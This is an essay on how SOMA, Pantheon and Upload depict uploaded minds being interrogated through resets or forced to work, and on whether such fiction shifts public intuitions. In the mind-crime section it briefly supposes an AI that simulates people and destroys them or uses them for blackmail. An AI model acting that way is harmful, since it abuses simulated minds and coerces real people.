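# Uploaded workers and interrogated simulations in SOMA, Pantheon and Upload

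## Uploading, the three works, and what a change in public intuition would be

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology in which a machine scans a person's brain in fine detail and a computer runs the result as software. If it worked, the software would remember the person's childhood, talk like them, and behave in new situations much as they would have. Nobody has uploaded a human being; the closest real work is the mapping and simulation of animal brains. Science fiction writers have used the idea for decades. Between 2015 and 2023, several games and television series dealt with what happens to a copied mind when somebody else owns the computer it runs on.

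Philosophers disagree about whether an uploaded mind would feel anything. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative theses, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They think a mind depends on the right pattern of computation, which can run on silicon as well as on neurons. They reject John Searle's view that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. The fiction mostly portrays uploads as conscious, in line with Bostrom and Shulman's view, because mistreating something that feels nothing would make a weak story.

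### What the owner of an upload can do

Uploading begins with a scan, the stored data from which a computer can start a digital person. The running person is called an upload. Scanning destroys the brain in some stories and leaves the patient unharmed in others.

Because a scan is a file, its owner can start it more than once. Two uploads from one scan wake with the same memories, and each has the same grounds for thinking itself the original. A reset restarts an upload from an earlier saved state, so it loses all memory since then and, as far as it can tell, nothing has happened. Deletion erases the running upload, the scan, or both. An owner who deletes the upload but keeps the scan can start the same person again later. The owner can also change how fast an upload runs. Bostrom and Shulman take subjective time to be proportional to the speed of computation, which would mean that an upload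 running a thousand times faster than a brain lives through about eleven months in an eight-hour shift.

None of these operations is wrong in itself. A backup would save an upload from a disk failure. Bostrom and Shulman think that "teleportation" from one computer to another can satisfy a mind's interest in survival, and need not be objectionable if the mind agrees to it. These operations become a problem when someone other than the upload controls them.

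A human prisoner who has held out under interrogation once knows that he can, remembers which promises were lies, and may die if the questioning goes too far. An interrogator who can reset a simulated prisoner has none of these problems, and only he learns from each attempt. If a trick works one time in twenty and each attempt is independent, sixty attempts give him about a 95 per cent chance that it works at least once.

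The reset erases the upload's memory of the ordeal, but the ordeal still took place. Bostrom and Shulman would also deny that the reset undoes the harm. They hold that a subject who goes through an experience many times has more of it, and that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one. The claim about two runs is contestable, and they offer it tentatively, like everything else on their list. But the case against the interrogator hardly depends on it, because if he changes the script each time, he produces a different ordeal each time.

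Uploading is useful to an employer mainly because uploads can be copied. When human workers refuse a job's terms, the employer has to improve the terms or find other workers, but an employer who can copy a scan needs only one person to agree. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a mind capable of informed consent should not work without it, but they warn that consent may not protect it. Someone might engineer the consent, or an unusually compliant individual might copy itself to meet the market's demand for compliance, creating an "enormous exploited underclass" whose members had all agreed to the job. Resets also help the employer, because a worker who restarts each morning from a rested and willing state never grows tired of the job or learns that it has been doing it for years.

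Unlike a human worker, an upload cannot leave unless its owner provides a way out. Its injuries are invisible from outside, and if it manages to destroy itself, the owner can restore it from the scan. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest that digital minds (software that has, or appears to have, mental states) may need some equivalent of child protection services, and that society should be able to monitor privately owned computers. One of their ideas is a digital inspector that reports any crime it finds and then discards its memories of the visit, much like a reset.

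### *SOMA*, *Upload* and *Pantheon*

Frictional Games released *SOMA*, a survival horror game directed by Thomas Grip and written by Mikael Hedberg, on 22 September 2015. The player controls Simon Jarrett, who sits down for an experimental brain scan in 2015 and seems to wake a moment later in 2104, in a ruined research station on the Atlantic floor, after a comet has devastated the Earth. He is an upload, running in the modified corpse of one of the station's staff. Partway through, a colleague copies him into a stronger body, and he discovers that the earlier Simon is still conscious in the previous body. The player has to decide whether to kill the earlier Simon or leave him there. The player also starts up a copy of a dead crewman, Brandon Wan, and questions it to get a code.

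*Upload*, a comedy that Greg Daniels created for Amazon Prime Video, ran for four seasons, from 1 May 2020 to 25 August 2025. Its hero, a young programmer named Nathan Brown, is dying after a crash in a self-driving car when his rich girlfriend has him uploaded to Lakeview, an expensive digital afterlife, on an account she holds. Horizen, the company that runs Lakeview, charges for upgrades and sorts its dead residents by how much someone is willing to pay.

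Craig Silverstein adapted *Pantheon*, an animated drama for adults, from short stories by Ken Liu. The first season premiered on the streaming service AMC+ on 1 September 2022, and the second on Amazon Prime Video in Australia and New Zealand in October 2023. In the series, two technology companies compete to perfect "Uploaded Intelligence" (UI), the characters' name for an upload, and put the people they have uploaded to work. One of these people is Vinod Chanda, an engineer whose boss has him kidnapped and scanned against his will.

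The British anthology series *Black Mirror* showed an enslaved copy on television before any of the three works appeared. In "White Christmas" (16 December 2014), a technician gets a woman's copy to agree to serve as her personal assistant by making six months pass for it in seconds.

### Mind crime, and two different wrongs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such things "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of machines far cleverer than people. He used the term for cases where an AI contains computations that matter morally and treats them badly. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book that year, gave the standard example in *Superintelligence 12*: an AI simulates human beings inside itself to learn about human psychology, and destroys them soon afterwards. She added that the AI might also use simulated people for blackmail, or create them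 to make someone outside unsure whether he is simulated himself.

Grace classed mind crime among the "malignant" failures of AI, which she defined as those that involve human extinction. One member of the group objected that it doesn't belong there, since it leaves actual humans free to go about their business and could easily happen more than once. The objection seems right as a point of classification. It also shows what is peculiar about mind crime, which can take place entirely inside a computer while life outside carries on undisturbed.

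In Bostrom's original use of "mind crime", the offender was an AI, whereas in the fiction it is a company or the player. The term has since spread to cover these cases. Nathan Rourke, whose 2025 book is titled *Mind Crime*, defines it as "the potential abuse, exploitation, and suffering" of digital minds, according to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching site at the University of Texas. This wider sense is the one that fits games and television, because it covers wrongs done to conscious minds inside a computer, whoever commits them. It includes at least two wrongs that people tend to treat as one.

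One is tormenting a simulated person to get information. Once the captor has the information, he has no further use for the mind. This is close to Bostrom's own example, except that a human runs the simulation. The other is forcing an uploaded person to work. Here the captor wants the work to continue, so he has reason to keep the mind functioning and perhaps even cheerful. Labour abuse means work that someone extracts by force, deceit or threat, or without pay, consent or the freedom to leave, and none of that requires pain. An upload who does a pleasant day's work, forgets it overnight and repeats it for ten years is abused even if she never suffers, because she never agreed to the ten years.

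So either wrong can occur without the other, and people may react to them differently. Someone who thinks that only suffering counts will be appalled by the interrogation but won't see why anyone objects to the contented worker's treatment. Someone who thinks that consent counts separately will object to both. Bostrom and Shulman take the second view about work, but they also hold that a mind's approval of having been made does not excuse making it if its life will probably be wretched. Both wrongs can also occur in one scene, as when a captor torments a mind to make it work.

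Brandon Wan consists of recorded lines and animation, so nobody suffers when a player questions him, and the scene matters for its effect on the player. Bostrom and Shulman say that people should not create suffering digital minds for entertainment. They accept systems that mimic suffering without consciousness, but note that someone might still object to the display on grounds of dignity or symbolism.

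### Four links

It is easy to believe that stories like these have taught the public to see digital minds as possible victims of labour abuse. The belief is really four claims in a row:

1. Enough people saw the works.
2. The works present the harm to uploads as labour abuse.
3. People's attitudes to digital minds changed.
4. The works caused the change.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. An intuition here is the judgement someone makes before going through any argument, such as whether an upload who works under threat of deletion is a victim or a program. Public intuition changes when the spread of such judgements across a whole population shifts, which takes much more than a fan being upset by the last episode. A series can also change what comes to mind without changing the judgement. A viewer might always have said, if asked, that enslaving a conscious copy would be wrong, and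 the series may only have given him a picture of it.

Sales and streaming counts are the obvious evidence of an audience, but they have to be converted into numbers of people. Someone who buys a game may never reach the relevant scene, and a few devoted viewers can account for many hours of viewing. The audience also has to be large for a change in national opinion to be measurable. If 2 per cent of adults watched a series and it changed the minds of a quarter of them, which would be a remarkable success for any piece of television, national opinion would move by half a percentage point. An ordinary survey of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points either way and could not detect that change. A work with a small audience might still have influenced a particular group, such as philosophers or people who build AI, but that is a separate claim and needs evidence about that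 group.

Establishing what the works present requires looking at their scenes, and then at what ordinary viewers took from them. Expert readings help less than they appear to. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin read *Upload* as a story of servitude. Horizen can edit, throttle or delete its residents, who have no legal personhood and "may be forced to engage in endless intellectual labor" for fear of deletion. The word "may" presents this forced labor as a possibility. Marinotti and Lubin reach their reading through copyright and contract law, asking who would own the jokes and golf shots that the dead produce, and a viewer who laughed at the upgrade fees may not have reached the same conclusion. Reviews, viewers' comments or interviews would show whether many did.

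Measuring a change in attitudes requires asking comparable samples the same question at least twice, and the first time should be before the works came out. This is a serious difficulty because the AIMS survey, in which the Sentience Institute repeatedly asks Americans about the moral standing of AI, began in 2021, six years after *SOMA* and a year after the first season of *Upload*. Only *Pantheon* premiered after it started. The wording also matters, because a question about cruelty to robots, or about AI in general, is quite different from one about the forced labour of an uploaded human being, and a rise in concern about torture would not establish a rise in concern about work.

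Cause is the hardest to establish. People who already sympathise with digital minds are presumably more likely to choose a series about them, so a gap between viewers and non-viewers proves little unless the same people were also surveyed before watching. Other events could also have changed opinion. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, between the two seasons of *Pantheon*, and millions of people began having conversations with software. Researchers can avoid the self-selection problem by randomly assigning people to watch a relevant or an irrelevant scene, then asking both groups the same questions. A difference between the groups would show that such a scene can shift opinion, at least for as long as the researchers keep checking. To conclude that these works did shift opinion outside the laboratory, researchers would also need evidence of the works' audience and of a change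 in public opinion.

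## SOMA: interrogating a copy of Brandon Wan

In *SOMA*, Simon Jarrett wakes on PATHOS-II, a station on the sea floor. The station's artificial intelligence, the WAU, follows its instructions to preserve human life without any sensible idea of what that means. It uses machinery to keep dying bodies going and loads copies of the crew's minds into robots. Simon's companion, Catherine Chun, is a copy too. The human Catherine was an engineer at Theta, one of the station's sites. She scanned her colleagues to put copies of them aboard the ARK, a simulated world in a capsule that she meant to launch into space, but she died before the launch. Her copy runs on Simon's omnitool, a handheld device for opening doors and working computers, and wants to launch the ARK.

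To reach the ARK, Simon and Catherine want Theta's submarine, the DUNBAT, which is behind a door locked with a security cipher. According to the annotated playthrough on LP Archive, the head of security, John Strohmeier, had ordered the submarine into quarantine after the WAU took control of it. Nobody left at Theta can tell them the cipher, but Catherine's old laboratory still holds a scan of Brandon Wan, who worked for Strohmeier. Catherine can evidently run a scan but not read one, so they can only find out what Wan knew by starting him up and asking.

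### Running Wan

To run the simulation, the player needs two chips for the laboratory's computer: one that holds a person and one that holds a simulated environment. The player finds the first in a storeroom by turning racks of ruined memory chips until an intact one appears. The second is in a box by the computer. The Escapist's guide tells players to take this second chip to the room with the scanning chair and copy an environment called "Scan Room" onto it. Back at the computer, the player plugs in both chips, picks "WAN, Brandon" from a list and presses "Upload".

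The player now chooses where Wan will wake, such as on a beach or in a ski lodge, and presses "Run". Wan wakes, Catherine tries to get the cipher from him, and he becomes suspicious and then frantic. The run ends without the cipher, and a different setting gives the same result. In *Stuck in Theta labs*, a forum post from the day after release, Grey Dragon (2015) reported that Wan panicked at every attempt.

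Jenelle Salisbury, a graduate student in philosophy, explained Wan's panic in *SOMA and I* (2018), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The people Catherine scanned expected to get up from the chair and have a copy of themselves somewhere else. They had not grasped that the copy would also remember sitting down and expect to get up. So when Wan's copy finds himself on a beach, it seems to him that no time has passed and something has gone terribly wrong. The player has already experienced this with Simon's scan at the start of the game.

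In *SOMA EP10* (2016), a post accompanying a recorded playthrough, the critic Shamus Young thought that Wan should have handled it better, having grown up around the technology. But according to *Timeline of events in SOMA* (2015), a fan chronology that the Reddit user elaine_benes compiled from the game's documents, Catherine learned the technique from one of the WAU's machines in June 2103 and scanned Wan on 25 August. By that account, he had eleven weeks at most to get used to the idea. A commenter under Young's post also pointed out that Wan is afraid of the WAU, and might reasonably take a strange place and a voice asking for security codes as an attempt to break into his mind.

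Catherine needs somebody Wan trusts. In his room in the crew quarters, the player finds and plays a recording of Alice Koster, the payload manager, with whom Wan had a relationship, and Catherine can then imitate her. Back at the computer, the player can now put "Alice" into the simulation. In Gamepressure's *Theta station*, the fullest walkthrough of the scene, the player tries this Alice on the beach and in the ski lodge before the Scan Room, and only the Scan Room works. There, Wan believes that his scan has just finished and that Alice is with him, and he gives up the cipher.

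The player may learn elsewhere what happened to Wan and Alice. In January 2104 Terry Akers, an officer from another site, attacked the crew of Theta. He had gone mad after consuming structure gel, the substance through which the WAU controls machines and bodies. During the attack Wan told Alice and Strohmeier over the radio that he would create a diversion so they could escape. Alice didn't escape, and according to LP Archive the WAU's creatures caught her and put her in a "dream" state in the tunnels under Theta. The woman whose voice Catherine borrows is therefore probably somewhere beneath the laboratory.

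Before the successful run ends, Catherine drops the act and tells Wan that he is a simulation. The fan wiki TV Tropes criticises her for this, since it got her nothing and made him suffer. One of Young's commenters called it "unnecessary and cruel", and another guessed that apologising made her feel better. So even this run, which had been the only calm one, ends with Wan learning what had terrified him in the others.

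Wan remembers nothing from one run to the next, because each starts from the same scan. The solution depends on this, since he would be unlikely to be fooled by Alice's voice if he remembered Catherine questioning him on a beach a minute earlier. The player must get the cipher from Wan at Theta before the story can continue. It is less clear whether the failed runs are also compulsory. Coconote's *Exploring Consciousness in Soma Game*, a transcript of a video essay, says that the story can't advance until the player has revived Wan several times. But The Escapist's guide has the player collect both chips and Alice's voice first, and mentions only one, successful run.

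Afterwards the player can delete the stored scans, including Wan's, shut down the computer, or do both, but the game requires neither. Deleting the scans would prevent anyone from interrogating another copy of Wan at that computer, though it presumably wouldn't affect the copy that Catherine's team had already put on the ARK. The cipher leads Simon and Catherine to another copied mind. According to LP Archive, the WAU has loaded a scan of a crew member into the DUNBAT.

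### Trial and error on a person

Players of adventure games solve puzzles by trial and error, and trying the wrong key or lever does no harm. The Wan scene uses the same method, but each wrong answer makes a man wake up somewhere impossible and panic. The player learns from his panic that the beach doesn't work, then that the lodge doesn't, and that a friendly stranger's voice isn't enough. A player who is thinking about the puzzle will listen to Wan's fear for information. Salisbury, who was plainly moved by the scene, still described it as needing "a few times to get the wording just right".

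Oddly, the solution looks like kindness. Keeping Wan from panicking also gets him to talk, so a player can sincerely try to calm him down. The wrong done to him is mostly torment in the failed runs, even if no one intends it, and mostly deceit in the last run, until Catherine confesses.

Wan's consent doesn't justify the interrogation either. He agreed to a scan so that a copy of him could live on the ARK. Nobody asked him whether interrogators could repeatedly start a copy on a simulated beach until it revealed something he had a duty to keep secret. Simon's case is similar. According to the *Timeline*, he agreed before his death in 2015 that his doctor could keep his scan for research, but "research" doesn't describe well what later happened to it.

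Young found the ethics "pretty tricky" but sided with Simon. He wrote that physical pain might have changed his mind, but this was upsetting someone slightly for twenty seconds in order to survive, and it was easier still because Wan "won't even remember being upset". The appeal to survival is a serious one, because as far as Simon and Catherine know, the ARK is the only future the human race has, and most people would frighten a stranger for less. But the twenty seconds have to be multiplied by the number of times they run the simulation.

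The appeal to memory is the weak part of Young's argument, since a reset doesn't undo the fear. His view of death in the same post weakens it further. He says that when someone dies, he cares about the continuity of their thinking, and that it hardly matters which cells do it. By that standard, each run starts a line of thought that stops for good when the run ends. One of his readers concluded that Catherine is killing Wan and starting up another copy, rather than resetting his memories.

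Young could reply that Wan survives in the scan. Losing a run would then be like losing the memory of a minute under sedation, which nobody thinks kills a patient. But the later copy never was the man on the beach and carries on none of his thoughts. They only share an earlier past. Neither the game nor the narrator of the video essay settles the matter. The answer determines how many times the player has killed Wan, but the player has frightened him the same number of times either way.

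### How the game treats copies

Simon and Catherine can't dismiss Wan's terror by saying he is only a program, because they are programs too. If a copy's terror doesn't count, then neither does Simon's wish to survive, and there is no reason to launch the ARK.

In *SOMA*, scanning always copies a mind rather than moving it, but the characters find this very hard to believe. Mark Sarang, an analyst at Theta, persuaded some of the crew that they would carry on as the copy if they died at the moment of scanning, and several killed themselves after their scans. Other characters talk about a "coin toss", as though they had an even chance of waking up as the copy.

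Simon believes in the coin toss almost to the end, even after Catherine has copied him into a stronger body and he has heard his earlier self speak from the old one. At the launch he is copied again, and this time the player stays with the Simon left behind. He shouts at Catherine that the people on the ARK are "not us". *The Ending of SOMA*, from Tampere University, notes the irony, since he is a copy too.

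Joshua Calixto's *It's Always Heads* explains why this works better in a game than in a film. A film audience sees a cut as a director's choice, but when *SOMA* cuts from Simon's scan in Toronto to the sea floor, the player carries on with the same controls. Players therefore make Simon's mistake along with him. They know from experience that waking up as a copy feels like nothing, which gives them a reason to believe in Wan's panic that dialogue could not have given them.

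### Carl Semken, and other cases where the player can choose

Other scenes let the player decide. The best known comes early, at a site called Upsilon. A malfunctioning robot killed Carl Semken, a worker there, as he was preparing to evacuate. Some months before, the WAU had probably copied his mind while he was using a pilot seat, a chair from which the crew steered machines by thought. That copy now runs in a damaged robot on the floor of an assembly hall and believes it is Carl, alive and human.

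Simon needs power for the communications centre, but the generator can't supply every room. The player logs on to the power system with a staff number, and one of the two that work is on the badge of Semken's corpse in a nearby corridor. The player can then free up power by pulling a lever in the assembly hall, which cuts off that room and hurts the robot, or by cutting the power at Flow Control, which lets a monster into the area. Gamepressure's *Comm station* recommends neither, but notes that a player who uses the lever won't have to deal with the monster. The walkthrough on the Soma Wiki calls the lever the safe method, warns that it has "distasteful consequences", and adds that a player who regrets pulling it can pull it again and take the other route.

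A writer at Critical Video Game Studies presents this choice as one between leaving Carl Semken in agony and killing him outright, but in both walkthroughs the second option cuts power somewhere else. In the walkthroughs' version, the player decides whether Carl or Simon suffers.

With Wan there is no second lever and no monster, so the player can't spare him by taking a risk. The plot needs a result from this scene, whereas the game's other life-and-death decisions are left to the player because the plot doesn't depend on them. The player can choose whether to help Sarah Lindwall, the last living human, die while she is on life support at the bottom of the abyss. The player can also choose whether to kill the earlier Simon, and Calixto points out that this choice has no effect on anything that comes later.

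The player also has to harm a copy of Vigdis Jonsdottir, the dispatcher at Upsilon. Before the player meets Semken, a robot in the Upsilon control station that runs on her scan is drawing power Simon needs, and the player has to pull out its cables. This takes two tugs, and only Wan's scene makes the player keep doing harm and get better at it.

### What Frictional said it was doing

Shortly before release, Frictional described the ideas behind the game in PlayStation Blog's *The complex philosophical conundrums fueling PS4 sci-fi horror SOMA*. The post began with the problem of other minds. We each know that we are conscious, and we infer that other people are too because they look and act like us. The inference is shakier for a robot. Frictional then asked whether a machine that is probably conscious should "get the same rights as us", and promised that players would face such questions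 "head-on". The post also discussed stroke patients who deny that an arm is paralysed, and the difficulty of getting an AI to value what people value. It didn't mention work, ownership or companies.

In his Game Developers Conference talk, *SOMA - Crafting Existential Dread*, Grip (2016) said the game was meant to explore the disturbing side of consciousness, the self and being human. He told Game Developer that the studio hadn't set out to make a horror game and that the subject turned out to be horrifying. According to Video Highlight's *SOMA*, a machine-made summary of the talk and so a rough guide to it, Grip took the Milgram and Stanford prison experiments as models and wanted players to feel at odds with themselves and to discover, as the game went on, that they had been doing worse and worse things.

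Getting there took years. Frictional's first plan, which it called the scene approach, was to let players wander through situations and react as they pleased. Frictional Games' *GDC 2016 Lecture Resources* (2016) lists this as a cornerstone that "ended up not working". In the summary's account, players got lost and lost interest, so Frictional brought back puzzles and gave each of them a layer of story. Grip's example is the Upsilon robot. The task is to pull some cables out of a machine, which is dull, so the team made the machine beg for its life while the player pulls. He also found that test players could go through the game's philosophical material without being touched by it until something forced them to face it, and the studio added life-and-death choices for that purpose. (Some players later returned the game over a scene of hurting a friendly robot, and he regarded that as a success.)

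The summary doesn't mention Wan, but his scene seems to use the same method at greater length. The player has the simple task of finding the right combination, and a person suffers when the player gets it wrong. If so, Frictional meant players to feel implicated, though that leaves open whether they should.

### Can a forced act implicate the player?

In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, volunteers followed an experimenter's instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. In *SOMA*, Catherine has a role similar to the experimenter's, and the player has the volunteer's. But Milgram's volunteers could refuse, and in the best-known version of the experiment about a third stopped before the end, which is what makes the obedience of the other two thirds disturbing. Players of *SOMA* have to interrogate Wan to finish the game, so doing it shows only that they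 wanted to finish.

One objection to calling the player complicit is that complicity requires being able to withhold one's contribution to a wrong, and the player could only have stopped playing. Stopping would not have spared anyone, because Wan is a set of recorded lines. If anybody chose to have a frightened man restarted until he talked, it was Frictional's writers. One of Young's commenters made roughly this complaint when they spoke of being "railroaded".

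Calixto answers that a player takes part where a viewer only watches, and that "we make this all unfold ourselves". It does feel that way, but a player who can only press the one available button contributes little to what happens. A better answer is the game scholar Ian Bogost's idea of procedural rhetoric, that rules can convey an argument when somebody acts them out. Nielsen (2026) explains the idea clearly in *The Didactic Potential in Science Fiction Video Games*, a thesis on other games. Nielsen's main example is *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border inspector with too little money and too many rules. By having to meet the quota, the player learns how decent people come to enforce bad laws. The lesson doesn't depend on the player being guilty of anything.

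Read this way, the Wan scene is an argument that anyone who can restart a prisoner without consequence will stop treating each attempt as something done to a person, without malice, simply because they want to solve the problem. Players learn this because it happens to them. Since the game requires the interrogation, this includes players who would have chosen the other lever for Carl.

The individual player may also bear some responsibility. Philosophers who follow Harry Frankfurt think that a person can be responsible for an act he couldn't have avoided, if he did it for his own reasons and not because he had no alternative. The plot didn't require a player to run Wan on the beach a second time to hear what he would say, or to walk off without a thought for the scans left on the computer. Neither act was wrong, since nobody was hurt, but a player may fairly be uncomfortable about it, and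 the game gives no hint beforehand that these moments matter.

So the objection succeeds on blame, and Frictional seems to have taken it seriously. In *Amnesia: Rebirth*, its 2020 horror game, the heroine can treat her unborn child's illness only with a substance extracted from people by torture and murder. Bullet Points Monthly's *Machinery of Complicity* (2020) describes how the game puts a victim in front of her and offers the player a choice. Players who go ahead have done something that others declined to do. The drawback is that players who decline never learn what going ahead is like.

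### Interrogation is not employment

The Wan scene in *SOMA* shows a small and rather pure case of mind crime by interrogation, committed by two desperate people who own nothing. Wan is deceived and frightened and has no say in what happens to him, but he does no work, so this is not labour abuse. He already knows the cipher. Once Simon has it, he and Catherine have no use for Wan, and they would have been glad never to need him.

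Elsewhere the game comes a little closer to showing forced work. The narrator of the video essay describes robots on the sea floor whose copied minds can no longer reflect on themselves and who carry on with "meaningless labor". But the WAU copied those minds to preserve them, as its instructions demand, and it doesn't profit from what they do. Carthage Industries, which secretly backed the WAU, plays no part in the story by the time Simon wakes up, because its offices were destroyed with the rest of the surface.

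Simon's treatment may be the nearest thing to labour abuse in *SOMA*. He hauls the ARK through the deepest part of the ocean believing that he might be the one who gets to live on it. According to the Tampere essay, Catherine understands that the coin toss is nonsense but uses it to keep him going, which would be work obtained by deceit. The video essayist is more charitable, saying that Catherine told Simon the truth and didn't press it on him when he misunderstood. Salisbury also thought that the confusion was mostly Simon's own. On either reading, Simon shares Catherine's aim and no one gets rich. *SOMA* is not a story about a company exploiting its uploaded staff, and a player who came away from it more worried about digital minds would most likely worry that they could be trapped, copied or tormented.

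## Pantheon: employees uploaded and put to work

In *Pantheon*, Logorhythms in the United States and Alliance Telecom in India upload employees and put them to work. The first season follows three of these uploads as they get free. The scan kills the person because a laser takes the brain apart "layer by layer" and records it down to the molecules, according to a line from the series quoted in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Pantheon* entry. The person and the upload therefore never exist side by side, unlike Simon and his copy in *SOMA*, but the company keeps the scan.

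### David Kim

David Kim, a Logorhythms programmer with four weeks to live, agreed to be scanned after his friend Peter Waxman, who ran the company's research, promoted uploading to him. David's wife Ellen called it suicide, while David saw it as a way to live forever (Lock, 2022, *‘Pantheon’ Season 1, Episode 2 Recap*). After scanning him, Logorhythms told Ellen that the upload hadn't fully worked, but kept him running for two years.

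David's consent is real but limited. He knew the procedure was irreversible and wanted it for his own reasons. But he wanted to go on living, and Logorhythms ran only the parts of him it could use. Freethink's *Pantheon creator Craig Silverstein on uploading our brains to the internet*, which draws on an interview, describes the companies as activating the analytical parts of their uploads' brains and routinely wiping their memories. An upload in that state can't withdraw his consent, because he doesn't know he gave it. The lie to Ellen kept the one other person likely to object on his behalf from doing so.

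Even so, the work stalled. Waxman tells Ellen in the second episode that David's productivity rose once the company added the emotional side of his mind. He then developed exponentially, his memories came back, and he began sending messages to his teenage daughter, Maddie. Silverstein told Freethink that the idea came from a study of chess masters whose emotional centres were active during play. As he describes it, the study shows that emotion accompanies good chess, but not that players would do worse without it. In the series, though, David does need emotion to do his best work, so Logorhythms can only get that work by restoring the part of him that wants to go home.

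Ellen and Maddie go to see Julius Pope, the chief executive. He refuses to hand over David's data, arguing that David's mind is the company's intellectual property. Ellen threatens him with a power of attorney and with publicity. A power of attorney normally ends when the person who granted it dies, so invoking it makes sense only if David is still alive. Yet Ellen has come to have him deleted because she thinks the upload is just a simulation, and only Maddie treats her father as someone with wishes.

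The argument fails, and David is freed through extortion instead. Maddie presses a button on a bracelet, which lets Laurie Lowell, an upload who has already escaped, take down the company's sites. Logorhythms starts losing millions of dollars a second, and Pope gives up the files.

David is still confined after he comes home. Ready Steady Cut's *Next Time On… Pantheon season 1, episode 5* (2022) recounts that when Maddie asks to see the world he lives in, she finds him stuck in a simulated office. The office is part of his data, so it moved with him, and he gets out only after Laurie teaches him how to use his new powers. Logorhythms then finds and destroys the servers he runs on. An escaped upload still needs a computer, so Laurie's husband has to buy replacements and put them in the Kims' basement.

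### Vinod Chanda

When Chanda signs with a competitor, his boss at Alliance, Ajit Prasad, calls him a traitor and has him kidnapped. Chanda is awake for the scan and pleads for his life. Signal Horizon's *AMC+’s Pantheon Episode 1 And 2 Recap And Review* gives Prasad a practical motive besides revenge, since a successful scan would bring him both an uploaded intelligence and a prisoner. Chanda may also have developed the technology that kills him. *Vinod Chanda and Laurie Lowell as Narrative Foils*, a fan essay by rogue_wildcard, credits him with developing Alliance's "knock-off" of the Logorhythms technology, though the episode recaps don't mention it.

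In the third episode Chanda is at work, with no memory of dying or of having lived through the same working day before. When his mother phones, he works harder. According to The Review Geek's recap of the episode, *Reign of Winter*, he writes 80 pages in 12 seconds, which to him are 12 days. At that rate he lives 86,400 times faster than the people watching him, and a year of his life would take them about six minutes. He writes fewer than seven pages in each of his days, which a diligent person could manage at an ordinary desk, but Alliance gets 12 days of work in 12 seconds.

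The difference in speed also casts doubt on the phone call. A real woman in Mumbai couldn't hold a conversation with a man who lives through a day in the time she takes one breath, so the mother who spurs him on is presumably part of the simulation. Alliance has worked out what would make this particular man try harder and built it in.

Alliance doesn't need to break Chanda's will, as the technician in "White Christmas" did to make a copy work, because Chanda thinks he already has a job and a reason to do it well. Telltale TV's *Pantheon Season 1 Episode 3 Review* (2022) calls this "almost more insidious" than a failure to see him as human, since his captors know he is human and exploit it. Another review, Asian Spaces' *Emotion is important for creative problem solving* (2022), takes its title from a line in the episode, so Prasad's people have evidently concluded, as Logorhythms did, that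 emotion matters to an upload's output.

It is not obvious that Chanda suffers in the loop. The Review Geek calls it "digital hell", and it is for a viewer who has just watched the scan. But each day by itself is an ordinary day at the office, including a call from his mother. After the murder, his case is close to that of the contented worker who forgets everything overnight. He feels more or less fine, although Alliance deceives him, doesn't pay him and gives him no way to leave.

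Alliance's hold on Chanda depends on his not knowing where he is, and he finds out from earlier victims. Prasad had experimented on people from the slums of Mumbai. Those uploads failed, but mute remnants of them survive in the system and come through the walls of the simulated office. One seizes Chanda and turns him towards a monitor showing footage of Chanda's brain surgery. The remnants teach him what an upload can do, and he escapes without alerting Prasad. Their position is even worse than that of Chanda, whom Prasad wanted for his skill, because Prasad used their brains only for practice.

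### Laurie Lowell and the flaw

Laurie was the first successful upload. She wrote high-speed trading algorithms for a Wall Street investment firm until a car crash put her in a coma, during which Logorhythms scanned her. According to rogue_wildcard, Logorhythms did the scan for her husband, Cody, in the hope of saving her life. The company told him the scan had failed, as it would later tell Ellen.

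Families do make decisions for unconscious patients, on the grounds that the treatment is for the patient's good. Logorhythms obtained a worker through such a decision. The recaps describe her captivity more than her duties, but the company presumably kept her for her talent for algorithms. Pope's argument about intellectual property would be even weaker for her than for David, because she had acquired her skills while working for somebody else.

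She is already free when the series begins, and at the end of the first episode she attacks Logorhythms to try to get David out. But she is dying of what the characters call the flaw. Every upload has it, and the more processing power an upload uses, the faster the flaw erodes its mind. In the fourth episode she breaks into David's simulated office and attacks him, blaming him for the flaw in her code, but he turns out to have it too. Two episodes later, according to Ready Steady Cut's *‘Pantheon’ Season 1, Episode 6 Recap* (2022), she is glitching more often and losing short-term memory. By the seventh episode she is beyond help.

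The flaw works like an occupational disease that progresses with the amount of work done, not with age. An upload that runs a thousand times faster therefore deteriorates sooner by everyone else's clock. An employer who works humans to exhaustion has to find new ones, but a company that saved a copy of an upload before the damage set in could discard the ruined worker and start the same one again. It would lose little by working each copy to destruction. The recaps don't show either company doing this routinely, but nothing in the technology prevents it. Escaping doesn't cure the flaw, so Laurie still needs a cure after leaving her employer, and the only serious attempt at one is a Logorhythms project.

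That project is Caspian Keyes, a teenage clone of Stephen Holstrom, the founder of Logorhythms. Holstrom died before he could remove the flaw, and left a plan for the company to clone him so that the clone could do it. Caspian believes he is an ordinary teenager with an abusive father and a frightened mother. Both are company employees, who are recreating Holstrom's miserable youth because they believe it made him a genius. In the same episode as Chanda's loop, a trauma is scheduled, so the father buys a hammer to break the mother's arm. He can't go through with it, so she breaks her own arm.

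Caspian is a biological human, but Logorhythms manages him much as Alliance manages Chanda, with false surroundings and a mother who is there to provoke a reaction, and the result is similar. According to Sci-Fi Bulletin's review of the seventh episode, he seems most alive when doing exactly what other people raised him to do. Bostrom and Shulman worry that somebody might engineer a digital mind's willingness to work, and Logorhythms has engineered it in a human child through his upbringing.

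### Uploads as a political question

Once free, Chanda wants other uploads for company. He anonymously sends the blueprints for the technology to six governments' intelligence agencies. Sanctuary's *Character Biography*, on a fan site, lists the countries as the United States, Britain, Israel, China, Russia and Iran. Chanda expects the agencies to target one another and so create more uploads, and he expects to persuade these uploads to join him in an online world without human beings. The agencies do create uploads, but keep them as hackers and weapons. Sci-Fi Bulletin's reviewer blames Chanda for "a new class of slaves", which is harsh given that he had been enslaved himself.

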